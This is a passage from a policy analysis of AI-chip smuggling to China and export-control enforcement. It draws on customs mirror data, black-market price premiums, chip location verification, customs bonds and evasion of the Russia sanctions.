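Customs records provide another kind of evidence. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz's September 2026 analysis for Epoch, compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, because exporting the chips to China breaks American rules but importing them may be legal in China. The importer can therefore declare them and pay the tax, while the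 exporter in Malaysia has a reason to declare them as something else.

At the price per unit of computing power in Epoch's Supermicro entry, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 180,000 H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of Epoch's total, through a single country. But part of the gap may not come from smuggling. Customs offices usually record imports by country of origin and exports by destination, so a server that Malaysia sends to Hong Kong and Hong Kong sends on to Shenzhen can appear as an import from Malaysia in China's figures but as an export to Hong Kong in Malaysia's. Some of the servers may also have held no restricted chips.

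C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks through public records, examined six months of government records and found a consistent pattern of chip movements. It counted only chips named in the documents, and says the result almost certainly understates diversion.

### Exposure, interception and punishment

"Detection" can refer to three different rates. The exposure rate is the share of smuggling that investigators or reporters eventually learn about, and Epoch's 25 percent figure is a rate of this kind. The interception rate is the share of shipments that the authorities stop. The punishment rate is the share of violations for which someone is penalized. Only the punishment rate is the detection probability p, which determines whether smuggling is profitable.

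Much smuggling can be exposed even if almost none of it is intercepted. According to Epoch, prosecutors in the Supermicro case say that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025 alone. Those servers now count as detected, but a buyer may still be using them.

Two seizures in Malaysia give some idea of how much smuggling is intercepted. Customs officers stopped 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit at Kuala Lumpur airport in June 2026 (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). In October they stopped another shipment, worth $12.2 million, whose shipping papers described it as electrical components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). If the whole trade gap was smuggling and the flow continued at $1.6 billion a year, these seizures, worth about $25 million together,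 stopped about 1.6 percent of it. If only a quarter of the gap was smuggling, they stopped about 6 percent. A seizure also counts toward p only if the smuggler, rather than a buyer who paid in advance, bears the loss.

Exposed smugglers do not always face a penalty. Some entries in Epoch's list come from dealers who described their deals to journalists, including brokers who called themselves William and Mike and account for 7,200 chips between them. Even after an indictment, some defendants are beyond the reach of American courts, as two of the four are in the Supermicro case. If half of the people in exposed schemes face a penalty and Epoch's 25 percent exposure rate is right, p is about 12 percent. Across Epoch's range of exposure rates, p would be between 5 and 40 percent, which is below the 41 percent at which a solvent firm broke even at April 2026 prices.

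Epoch's rate also measures volume, so a few large schemes dominate it. Suppose one group moves 100,000 chips and gets caught, while nine others move 10,000 each and escape. Investigators have then exposed 53 percent of the chips but only one scheme in ten. A newcomer planning a small deal should care about the detection rate for schemes of similar size, most of which may go undetected.

### What a price premium can reveal

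Prices are useful because they reflect smugglers' own assessment of the risk. A smuggled server must sell in China for enough to cover its price abroad, freight, commissions, and the expected penalty for the marginal smuggler, who only just finds the trade worthwhile. If servers are scarce, the price also includes a scarcity rent, the extra profit sellers make because buyers lack alternatives.

The premium therefore sets an upper limit on the expected penalty. If it is small, the marginal smuggler can't expect much punishment, but a large premium may reflect punishment or scarcity, and the price alone isn't enough to tell which.

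The rental market showed little sign of a premium in 2024. Grunewald and Fist cite a Financial Times report from that September that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. But some purchases did carry a premium. Epoch lists one order that cost about $180 million from the manufacturer and resold for $230 million, a 28 percent markup, and another that cost about $50 million and resold for $103 million.

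Lee and Li's *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels* reports that by July 2025 a rack of eight B200 chips cost 3 to 3.5 million yuan in China, 50% above the standard price. Traders reportedly sold more than $1 billion of Nvidia hardware in three months that year. The later figures are for the newer B300 server and come from Pan and colleagues for late 2025 and April 2026, Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* for June, 财经杂志 for September and October, Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026) for November, and 方 for December.

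| Date | Price in China | Price in the United States | Markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan ($586,000) | $500,000 | 17% |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | $550,000 | 82% |
| June 2026 | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | $400,000 to $550,000 | 100–175% |
| September 2026, asking | Over 15 million yuan ($2.2 million) | $550,000 | 300% |
| 10 October 2026, asking | Over 17 million yuan ($2.5 million) | $550,000 | 350% |
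| 9 November 2026 | $2.8 million | $550,000 | 410% |
| 3 December 2026, asking | $3 million | $550,000 | 450% |

(The dollar figures for September and October use April's exchange rate, and the rows from November assume that the American price had not changed.)

The late-2025 price is the most informative one in the table. It left a dealer $86,000 a server to cover freight, commissions and the risk of punishment, so a solvent firm broke even at a p of only about 9 percent. At Epoch's 25 percent, the expected fine alone would have been $250,000. Smugglers still supplied servers at that price, so either punishment was much rarer than exposure or the sellers didn't expect to be able to pay the fine, and probably both.

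The autumn prices are much weaker evidence. 财经杂志 follows a trader who flew from Nanjing to Shenzhen in August to find B300 servers. He went to a hotel where an owner of servers was said to be staying and found forty or fifty people waiting, all of whom turned out to be middlemen like him. After two months he hadn't closed a deal. Middlemen in such a market may pass quotes to one another when there is no server for sale, and buyers who fear fraud will pay less than sellers ask.

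### Why prices rose

Worldwide demand explains only a small part of the increase. Between late 2025 and April 2026, the B300's price rose 10 percent in the United States and 75 percent in China. 方 reports that the hourly rent for a B300 in the United States later fell from $7.72 in October to $7.19 in late November, while rents in China rose by almost 10 percent from mid-November.

Several factors raised prices inside China at the same time. Four sources told Pan and colleagues that prices had climbed since early in the year and rose sharply once the grey market came under pressure after the March charges against Supermicro's co-founder. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, adds that investigations in Taiwan and Malaysia closed re-export routes that traders had relied on.

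Demand grew just as quickly. Three Chinese developers, MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen, reported that use of their models in February and March was up to six or seven times the December level. Beijing also blocked lawful imports that might have capped black-market prices. After Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200, Chinese customs received instructions to stop the chips at the border, and the US Commerce Secretary later confirmed that Nvidia had sold none to Chinese companies.

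The prices of older chips help separate these causes. Tom's Hardware reports that servers with the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, rose from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 in June 2026. Many of these servers were already in China, some bought lawfully before the controls. Their owners can resell them there without breaking Chinese law, so the price includes little or no expected penalty. Yet it rose faster than the B300's price over the same months. Most of the A100 increase must therefore be scarcity rent, and the B300's price very likely includes a large scarcity rent too.

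This doesn't settle whether the crackdown helped raise prices, since seizures and arrests also create scarcity. The number of servers that got through would separate the two explanations, because a crackdown raises the price and lowers the quantity, while stronger demand raises both. Nobody has published an estimate of that number for 2026, and Epoch's figures stop at the end of 2025. Resellers say B300 servers are out of stock, which points to a fall in quantity, but they have a reason to say so if they want a higher price.

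Some smugglers have also changed routes. TechSpot's *Nvidia chip smugglers are now buying in Europe* (2026) reports that sellers began sending shipments through Europe in late 2025 and have since sent more. Longer routes cost more, so part of the premium may reflect the change of route. Any such increase in the premium would mean that enforcement had made smuggling more expensive without stopping it.

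The remote-access rule of November 2026 came too late to explain most of the increase, because asking prices had already reached 17 million yuan five weeks earlier. It did widen the gap between the Chinese and foreign markets. ChinaTalk had estimated that Chinese companies could use about 1 million H100-equivalents in foreign data centres, more than twice its estimate of all smuggled capacity. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers outside China offered thousands of B300s after the rule restricted that access. Two people told CNBC that the chips had been meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies. The rule thus left unwanted B300s in Asia while buyers in China were offering several times the American price, which created a clear incentive to smuggle the chips in.

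### What higher prices mean for the remaining smugglers

A price rise can make smuggling as a whole more profitable even if enforcement reduces the number of servers smuggled. Suppose smugglers moved 1,000 servers at late-2025 prices, for a combined gain of $86 million before costs. If a crackdown halved that number while the price rose to April's level, they would gain $225 million. At the December asking price, they would gain the original $86 million from 35 servers.

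People who own property in the United States or run an established company have the most to lose, so they are likely to leave first when the risk rises. The trade then passes to people who are less threatened by fines and prison, and the same penalties deter a smaller share of those who remain. 财经杂志 reports that most newcomers attracted by high prices earn nothing, so the profit probably goes to the few who control real servers and a working route.

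Given the rule's purpose, though, the price buyers pay matters more than what smugglers earn. With $1 billion, a Chinese company could buy about 1,700 B300 servers in late 2025, 1,000 in April 2026, and 333 at the December asking price. Pan and colleagues report that many Chinese technology companies avoid owning Nvidia hardware outright because they fear American sanctions, so the threat of a penalty affects buyers with large businesses to protect. 方, citing Reuters, says that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips. This deprives smugglers of customers, but it also gives Chinese chipmakers the revenue to improve.

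### Location verification and transfer notices

The most discussed way to raise p is location verification, which lets a regulator check where a chip is after it leaves the United States. In the signal-based version, a chip replies to a server at a known place, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip can't be more than 600 kilometres away if the round trip takes four milliseconds.

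The advantage over inspections is that dummy servers would fail the test. Grunewald and Fist point out that the test would also identify which devices went missing, and so the exporters and later owners who handled them. Investigators, who now often start with a tip, could start with a missing chip and its chain of sales.

A silent chip may be broken, switched off or cut off from the internet for security. Suppose exporters ship 100,000 chips, 2,000 end up in China and stop replying, and 5 percent of the rest are silent for innocent reasons. The regulator then has 6,900 silent chips, of which 29 percent were smuggled. Investigating those is much better than investigating all 100,000, but a chip's silence doesn't prove that anyone smuggled it. The method also can't detect chips already in China unless they need an update that adds the feature.

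Better exposure leads to more punishment only if courts can reach the culprits. If location verification raised the exposure rate from 25 to 90 percent and courts could still reach only half of the culprits, the probability of punishment, p, would rise from about 12 to 45 percent. That would deter a solvent firm at April prices but not at December asking prices, and it would have little effect on a shell company. The larger benefit may come from the effect on intermediaries, because a seller whose customers' chips regularly stop responding would find it hard to deny knowing that something was wrong.

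The Chip Security Act would make some form of checking compulsory, but it was not yet law in early December 2026. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reproduces a July article reporting that the sponsors of the Senate's annual defence bill planned to include the act in that bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that negotiators were still working on the text in mid-November and expected to release it in December.

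The committee's version gives the Commerce Secretary up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, but doesn't specify which kind. Options include location signals and periodic audits at the buyer's premises. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced. The objection is strong because the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly had time to prepare dummy servers. If the Secretary chose audits alone, a seller could comply with the law through the kind of check that allegedly failed in that case.

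The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says that Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. If Foster's account is right, the remaining obstacles are cost and commercial reluctance.

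Transfer notices would need less technology. Grunewald and Fist proposed in 2025 that BIS use its existing powers to require a notice whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner. This would mainly make violations easier to prove. An unreported resale would itself be a violation, so agents could act while the chips were still in the transit country.

A general duty of this kind remains a proposal, though governments have adopted parts of it. BIS's November rule makes American-owned exporters report certain shipments to five countries, and Malaysia has required permits for moving American AI chips since 2025. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2025) paired location verification with a duty on licence-holders to notify the government. That duty would miss buyers who got their servers through a domestic American sale, which needs no licence. Insiders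 could report some of these buyers, and in May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to reward them for it (Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025)), but the bill still needs the House's approval.

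## Customs enforcement: natural experiments and unpaid duties

Evidence on what deters chip smugglers is thin because nobody can observe the same smugglers under two different rules. Tariff evasion is easier to study because tariffs vary by product and change from year to year. Economists have used this variation to measure how evaders respond to larger profits and closer inspection.

### Comparing both countries' records

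A shipment between two places should appear in trade statistics twice, as an export from one and an import into the other. If the recorded exports exceed the recorded imports, importers may have hidden some of the goods or understated their value. Economists call this comparison the mirror-data method. It works for tariffs because the exporter usually owes no tax on the goods, so it has little reason to misreport them.

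The best-known study, *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (Fisman and Wei 2004), compared Hong Kong's figures for its direct exports to China in 1998 with China's figures for imports from Hong Kong, for about 1,660 products. The gap was wider for products that China taxed more heavily. Each extra percentage point of tax (tariff plus value-added tax) lowered China's figure relative to Hong Kong's by about 3 percent. For example, if Hong Kong recorded $100 million of exports of a product and China recorded $80 million of imports, a ten-point tax increase would lower China's figure to about $59 million, assuming the real trade stayed the same.

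The gap was wider for a heavily taxed product when similar products carried a low tax, which suggests that importers declared it as one of them. In 1996, for example, the tax on closely related kinds of furniture differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the gap was 64 percent higher for the most heavily taxed kinds than for the least taxed. China then introduced a uniform rate, and the 64 percent difference shrank to about 3 percent in 1997. Importers also understated prices, but Fisman and Wei found no evidence that they understated the total quantity of goods.

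With evasion on this scale, raising a tax can reduce revenue. At a 36 percent tax, which was China's average, $80 million of declared imports bring in $28.8 million. At 37 percent, importers would declare only about $77.6 million, and revenue would fall to $28.7 million even if actual imports did not shrink.

Mirror data have a serious flaw, which is clear in this study. Hong Kong mostly passes on goods made elsewhere, and Chinese officials sometimes recorded those goods as coming from Hong Kong itself. For the average product, China therefore recorded more imports than Hong Kong recorded direct exports, so treating the gap as the amount of evasion would give a negative figure. The study's estimate of how evasion changes with tax rates still holds because China taxed the goods equally however officials recorded them, so these errors should be no more common for highly taxed products.

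The gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade lacks this protection because it is a single total rather than a comparison between products. A better test would be whether the gap is wider for servers that the chip rules cover than for similar ones they don't, and whether it widened when the rules changed. This is hard to test because ordinary servers and AI servers share the same trade codes. Unit prices could help separate them, since an AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, but a smuggler can misstate the price too.

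Evasion barely responded to the tax at low rates but rose markedly once the tax passed about 34 percent. Fisman and Wei note that this fits a fixed cost of evading, which is worth paying only when the profit is large enough. If chip smuggling has similar fixed costs, the jump in the B300's markup from 17 percent to 82 percent may have drawn in many more people than it would have if smuggling rose steadily with the markup.

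### Trade through a middleman port

Goods often travel through a trading hub, or entrepôt, on the way to their final market. Good harbours and experienced traders explain much of this, but Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei found in *Outsourcing Tariff Evasion* (2008) that some of it was a way to evade tariffs. They studied exports to China from 29 countries between 1996 and 2001. China charged the same tariff whether goods came directly or through Hong Kong, so importers had no lawful tax reason to use Hong Kong. Yet the share of exports travelling that way rose by 0.29 percentage points for each extra percentage point of tariff.

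At the average tariff of 19 percent, that comes to about 5.5 percentage points, or almost a quarter of all the trade that went through Hong Kong. The estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.17 points when it rests only on changes in the tariff on the same product over time, which rules out lasting differences between products as an explanation. Evasion would then account for about 9 to 14 percent of the indirect trade. The pattern disappeared for products that China mostly exempted from tariffs, as expected if evasion was the reason for the detour.

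Chips also travel through hubs, but until recently buyers in Malaysia or Thailand, unlike buyers in China, often needed no licence. Real data centres in Southeast Asia bought chips for this reason, so a large flow of servers through a country is much weaker evidence of smuggling than the Hong Kong pattern was.

### More inspections in the Philippines

By 1990 the Philippine government was paying private firms to inspect imports from nine Asian economies, including Japan, Hong Kong and Singapore, before the goods left port. Shipments declared at less than $5,000 were exempt, and importers avoided inspection by splitting up large orders or understating their value. That year the government cut the limit without warning, to $2,500 in May and $500 in November. Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, used these cuts as a natural experiment, comparing imports from the nine economies with imports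 from everywhere else, which did not need this inspection.

The reform reduced the shipments it targeted, those worth between $500 and $5,000, from 5.1 to 3.7 percent of imports from the nine economies, while their share stayed at 1.9 percent elsewhere. But the share going to export processing zones, where licensed factories may import materials free of duty and without inspection, rose from 4.9 to 9.1 percent, compared with 5.2 to 5.7 percent elsewhere. Weighting each group's trade by its size before the reform, Yang estimates that traffic worth 2.7 percent of imports from the nine economies moved to the zones, and that 1.7 percent left the newly inspected category. He could not reject the possibility that total duty avoidance stayed the same.

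The reform also lost money. Yang's estimates for the fifteen months after the final cut are:

| Effect on Philippine revenue | $ million |
|---|---|
| Extra duties from closing the loophole | +21.9 |
| Inspection fees saved on traffic that moved elsewhere | +2.7 |
| Fees for the new inspections | −28.0 |
| Duties lost on traffic that moved elsewhere | −33.3 |
| Net effect | −36.8 |

The government paid at least $225 in fees to inspect each of about 125,000 newly inspected shipments and collected about $176 in extra duty per shipment, so the policy would have lost money even if no traffic had shifted.

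Some of the shift may have been lawful, since a factory that had been evading duty on imported materials could have moved into a zone, where it owed none. Manufacturers from the nine economies might also have expanded in the zones for other reasons. But Yang found no sign that the two groups were diverging in the eighteen months before the reform, and the shift was larger for products with higher tariffs, as evasion would produce.

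Yang's model explains how more enforcement can leave as much smuggling as before, or more. An importer who would owe T in duty chooses the share s of goods to smuggle. Smuggling costs a fixed amount F plus c × s², where c reflects the risk and effort of the method. The profit is

T × s − c × s² − F

and the best share is T / (2c). Suppose an importer would owe $1 million. Splitting shipments has no fixed cost and a c of $1 million, so the importer smuggles half of the goods and gains $250,000. Using a zone costs $300,000 to set up and has a c of $600,000, so it would yield only about $117,000. If new inspections raise the c of splitting shipments to $2.5 million, that method yields only $100,000. The importer switches to the zone and now smuggles 83 percent of the goods.

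An importer who would owe only $500,000 could not recover the cost of setting up in a zone, and so keeps splitting shipments but smuggles 10 percent of the goods instead of 25 percent. Targeted inspections can therefore deter small evaders and push large ones towards a method that lets them cheat more.

Chip smugglers who lose a transit country face a similar choice. Suppose a new route, with its front companies, plausible customer and freight forwarder, costs $5 million to set up. At late-2025 prices, a group that gains $86,000 per server would need to move 59 servers to recover that cost. At April 2026 prices, it would need to move 12. Prices were higher still in November 2026, when BIS singled out five countries for closer control, so the cost of opening a route through a sixth country is unlikely to stop a well-funded group.

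Displacement isn't always this large. Yang notes that earlier studies, mostly of street crime and drugs, usually found little or none. The Philippine zones were an unusually convenient alternative, because goods entered them duty-free and officials had little reason to look closely. Abuse of these zones is also the nearest customs equivalent of chip diversion, because the goods enter lawfully and the breach comes only when someone sells them outside the zone.

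### The duties nobody paid

Antidumping duties are extra tariffs on goods that foreign companies sell at unfairly low prices. In the United States, they provide the closest record of what happens when people who owe the government money have no assets to seize. The importer pays an estimated duty when the goods arrive. The Commerce Department later calculates the final rate, and US Customs and Border Protection (Customs) sends a refund or a bill for the difference. Customs collects duties against foreign subsidies the same way.

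Customs is much better at collecting estimated duties than the increases it bills later. According to GAO's *Antidumping and Countervailing Duties* (2019), Customs collected about $19 billion in estimated duties for fiscal years 2001 to 2018. It collected another $1.6 billion from later increases, but $4.5 billion of such bills, including interest, remained unpaid in May 2019. Customs had thus received about a quarter of what it billed later.

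Customs collected about 480,000 of the 544,000 later bills, but the unpaid ones were much larger. Twenty importers owed about 43 percent of the unpaid total, an average of nearly $100 million each. GAO notes that importers often can't be found and that Customs often has no valid contact details for them. The bills take an average of about two and a half years to arrive, and one in ten takes at least five and a half.

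This record is an unusually good test of the judgment-proof theory because detection is hardly an issue. Customs knows which goods came in, who imported them and how much is due, yet it collects only about a quarter of the value. Unpaid bills don't always reflect bad intent, though. Final rates can far exceed the estimate, and the average increase on the unpaid bills was 198 percent, so some honest importers may have gone bankrupt.

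Limited assets also let some importers gain when the duty rate falls without bearing the loss when it rises. GAO found that the final rate rose 18 percent of the time, fell 19 percent of the time and otherwise stayed the same. A solvent importer gets a refund when the rate falls and pays more when it rises, but a company whose owner is ready to abandon it can collect the refund and leave any additional duties unpaid.

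Customs requires a bond to cover this risk, but the usual formula sets it very low. The bond is the greater of $50,000 and 10 percent of the duties, taxes and fees the importer paid the year before. Suppose an importer brings in $10 million of goods each year and pays an estimated duty of 20 percent, or $2 million. Its bond is $200,000. If the final rate turns out to be 60 percent, the importer owes another $4 million for the year, and the bond covers 5 percent of that.

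For a while, importers who bought from a new foreign exporter could post a bond instead of a cash deposit while Commerce worked out that exporter's rate. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Remedies* cites a GAO estimate that abuse of this privilege accounted for about 40 percent of the duties that went uncollected in fiscal years 2001 to 2007. Congress suspended the privilege from April 2006 to June 2009. The rule gave newcomers easier terms than established traders, even though the newcomers included many of the people most likely to disappear. Harrington's watch-list scheme has the same weakness when new companies start in good standing.

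### The shrimp bond

Customs tried to fix the bond problem in 2004. It had found $130 million of uncollected duties for 2003, including $85 million on crawfish, according to GAO's *International Trade* (2006). Importers of farmed food and seafood tended to be small, indebted and new to the business, and Customs decided to demand much larger bonds from them. It chose shrimp as the test case because shrimp imports were worth about $3 billion a year and were about to face new antidumping duties. Stephen Hilsen, a Customs analyst, told the trade publication FreightWaves that the bonds were a "catastrophic insurance policy".

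The new formula multiplied the duty rate by the value of the importer's shipments over the previous year. An importer with $1 million of shrimp and a 40 percent duty had to add $400,000 to its $50,000 bond. The bond of the $10 million importer in the earlier example would rise from $200,000 to at least $2 million, enough to cover half of the $4 million bill. Customs estimated that the $146 million of shrimp bonds it received would cover an 85 percent increase in the duty rates, compared with 28 percent under the old formula.

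The cost to honest importers was higher than Customs had expected. Its officials had estimated the extra premiums but hadn't considered that the companies selling the bonds might demand collateral. These companies typically asked for collateral equal to the full bond and kept it for several years. If capital costs 8 percent a year, the importer with $1 million of shrimp pays $36,000 a year, before the premium, to keep $450,000 locked up. That is 3.6 percent of the shrimp's sales value. The importer pays more if it must post collateral for new imports before the earlier collateral is returned.

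Small importers told GAO that they found it harder to compete, and some said others had left the trade. But the number of shrimp importers fell only from 553 in the first half of 2005 to 550 in the first half of 2006, while the 25 largest increased their share of imports from 26 to 31 percent. GAO warned that the new duties took effect at the same time, so nobody could say how much of the change the bonds had caused.

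The bonds also encouraged the problem they were meant to solve. Some American buyers began to insist that their foreign suppliers act as the official importer and provide the bond. Those suppliers often had no assets in the United States, so Customs had little hope of collecting more than the bond covered. A chip rule that required bonds only from American buyers could likewise push purchases towards foreign companies.

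Thailand and India challenged the bonds at the World Trade Organization in 2006. They argued that no shrimp importer from any of the affected countries had ever failed to pay an antidumping duty, a complaint that gave *Guilt by Association*, an analysis of the case, its title. In July 2008 the organization's Appellate Body accepted that the United States could ask for reasonable security and let the general bond policy stand, but it ruled that the bonds were not reasonable as applied to shrimp. Customs ended the shrimp bonds for new shipments on 1 April 2009 (Federal Register, 2009). John Williams, who ran a group of American shrimp producers, complained that Customs had dropped "the only effective program" for collecting the duties, according to the Southern Shrimp Alliance's *CBP Removes Enhanced Bonding Requirements on Shrimp Imports* (2009).

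American importers also won in the U.S. Court of International Trade. In *National Fisheries Institute v. United States Bureau of Customs and Border Protection* (2009), Judge Timothy Stanceu held that imposing such large bonds only on shrimp importers was arbitrary. He also found it unreasonable to demand security so far above the cash deposit, which Commerce is supposed to set as accurately as it can. In 2010 the court issued a permanent injunction requiring that the importers' old bonds be cancelled without delay.

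Nobody can say whether the bonds would have reduced defaults, because shrimp importers had no record of defaulting. The wider problem of unpaid duties certainly got worse. GAO's *Antidumping and Countervailing Duties* (2008) put uncollected duties at a little over $600 million. Eleven years later the total was $4.5 billion, though that figure includes interest and many more years of bills.

The WTO case was decided under a rule about security for antidumping duties, so it wouldn't decide whether a bond on chip buyers is legal. But both rulings suggest that Customs erred by basing the bond on the product rather than the importer's own record. Customs has since worked on statistical models that would set each importer's bond according to its risk. In one test, models built on data from 2007 to 2015 identified more than 95 percent of the importers who failed to pay in the next two years. That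 result is impressive only if the models wrongly flagged few reliable importers. Trade representatives on Customs' advisory committee said the proposed formula would require too much bond coverage.

A model of this kind would be harder to build for chips. Customs can learn the traits of bad importers from hundreds of thousands of paid and unpaid bills, whereas BIS has a few dozen known chip diverters at most.

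### Recent enforcement

Customs has lately found much more evasion. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Reports More Than $1 Billion in Duties Owed Under EAPA*, from August 2026, reports that the agency found over $1 billion in additional duties under the Enforce and Protect Act, apparently within a year. The act targets importers who evade antidumping and anti-subsidy duties, for example by misstating where goods come from. A common form of this is transshipment, in which goods are sent through a third country to disguise their origin. Customs said the total was a first in the programme's ten years and 300 percent above its annual average, which implies that a normal year brought about $250 million.

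The jump is as hard to interpret as the rise in BIS's totals. The $1 billion is also the amount importers owe, and if they pay at the rate GAO found for other late bills, Customs will collect about $260 million of it.

Anyone with an interest, including a competing importer, can report suspected evasion to the programme. A company that pays its duties loses sales to one that doesn't, so it has both the knowledge and the motive to complain. Chip diversion has fewer natural informants. A lawful seller may occasionally lose a customer to a smuggler, but some American company also made a profit selling the server that was diverted. That leaves employees as informants, so a reward for insiders matters more in this trade.

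### Goods at the border and goods abroad

Customs officers have a great advantage over export agents because they hold goods that the importer wants. Customs can require a deposit before releasing the goods, and it collected $19 billion this way from the same trades that left billions in later bills unpaid. Chips bound for China enter through Chinese customs, whose officers have no reason to enforce an American rule.

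The United States holds the servers only before they leave, when the sale still looks lawful, and it never holds them if the first buyer is inside the country. It could ask for a deposit before export, but the deposit would have to be large enough to deter smuggling. An importer who pays an overdue tariff with interest has largely undone the harm, whereas no payment can undo a forbidden buyer's two years of using a server.

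Transit countries are the only place where customs officers could hold the servers after their diversion has begun but before they reach China. Malaysia's permit rule gives its officers a domestic law to enforce, and they have seized servers. But seizing servers bound for China mostly protects an American policy, whereas seizing smuggled televisions recovers unpaid duty for the Malaysian treasury.

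## Sanctions enforcement: rerouted trade and pressure on banks

The export bans on Russia are a much larger test of what happens when transit countries don't adopt the same rule. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies banned exports to Russia of weapons components, machinery, luxury goods and many other products. China, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates did not join the bans, and the Russian government wanted the goods to arrive.

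In *Trade Sanctions*, Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) matched a hand-collected list of the bans with Russian customs records. The banned trade had made up 36 percent of the value of Russia's imports before the war. Imports of a product from a country that had banned it, such as ball bearings from Germany, fell by 55 percent compared with other imports. But countries on good terms with Russia sold it far more of the same products, nearly all of them made elsewhere. In the June version, they estimated that total imports of banned products fell by about 30 percent, so new routes and suppliers made up for roughly half of the loss.

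Russian firms that had relied on the banned imports lost 14 percent of their revenue, but imports of critical components used directly in weapons did not fall. The arms industry, the bans' main target, seems to have been best able to find new suppliers.

### Shipments that never arrived

One early route ran through Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic, which belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods can pass between them with few checks. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) uses monthly exports from the EU and Britain to simultaneously compare these countries with the rest of the world, the periods before and after the bans, and banned goods with other goods. Exports of banned goods to the three countries rose 25 to 45 percent more than exports of other goods. The new routes appeared within two to four months.

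About half of the extra goods never reached the country named on the export papers. In 2017–21, Armenia and the Kyrgyz Republic recorded 89 to 110 percent of the vehicle parts that the EU and Britain reported sending them, but in 2022 they recorded only 30 percent. Trucks to these countries normally cross Russia, so the missing parts presumably stayed there.

This evidence also comes from mirror data, but it is stronger than the gap between Malaysian and Chinese records of the server trade. Here, the two sets of records had matched closely for five years, the gap then widened most for banned goods, and EU trade with India showed no such change.

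The extra exports of banned goods to the three countries came to about $5 billion, less than 10 percent of the fall in direct sales to Russia. That share is for thousands of products combined. For more than 450 of them, the extra exports replaced over half of the lost direct sales, and for portable computers they exceeded the lost sales. A chip rule covers only a few product lines, so the share replaced through rerouting could be much higher.

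The EU responded in February 2023 by banning dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, from transit through Russia. The missing trade in those goods then shrank relative to that in other goods, though it didn't disappear. This is fairly good evidence that extending a rule to cover a known route reduces evasion. But the ban also made trade harder for honest importers in Armenia and Central Asia, who have few other land routes from Europe.

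The rerouted trade was large for the countries it passed through. Chupilkin and colleagues estimate that the extra imports from the West, China and Türkiye reached as much as 90 percent of the Kyrgyz Republic's GDP at an annual rate. If local traders, warehouses and truckers kept 5 percent of the value of these imports, the country gained about 4.5 percent of GDP. The threats in BIS's November 2026 chip rule against governments that tolerate violations would have to outweigh gains of this kind.

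### Hong Kong, Türkiye and the Gulf

Russia's import records show the other routes. *Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024) uses the brand names in individual transaction records to track Western goods regardless of who sold them. After the bans, direct sales of Western brands fell by about 70 percent. By 2023, traders in countries that had not joined the bans were replacing about a fifth of the lost direct trade in industrial and dual-use goods. China, Türkiye, Hong Kong, the UAE and Serbia handled the most. Russian buyers also switched to brands from neutral countries, which replaced another 23 percent of the lost trade in dual-use goods and 39 percent in industrial goods.

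The closest parallel to AI chips is a list of 50 types of goods, many of them electronic, that the allies consider most useful to Russia's weapons makers. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), a report from the research institute of the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE), found that Russia's imports of these goods fell by more than half for an extended period. About 75 percent now come from China. Hong Kong became the leading source of integrated circuits, the most sensitive group, but its monthly sales barely replaced those of the Netherlands alone, and some of the circuits were probably Western products resold at a markup.

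Other researchers find that Russia recovered much more of its imports. Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues concluded in *Enforcing export controls learning from and using the financial system* (2025) that imports of battlefield goods had returned almost to their pre-invasion level. Astrov (2024) put Russia's supply of high-priority goods in 2023 at between 60 and 170 percent of the 2021 level. Emlinger and Lefebvre report in *Working Around Sanctions* (2025) that countries outside the bans had fully replaced two thirds of strategic products.

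The data probably explain part of the difference. The KSE tracker uses figures reported by Russia's trading partners, because Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures. The UAE reports nothing at this level of detail, although an earlier KSE investigation traced about 5 percent of Russia's 2023 imports of these goods to it. KSE also suspects that official figures for China and Hong Kong are too low. Countries under American pressure have a reason to hide this trade, so their reports will tend to make the controls look more successful than they are.

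### What Russia paid

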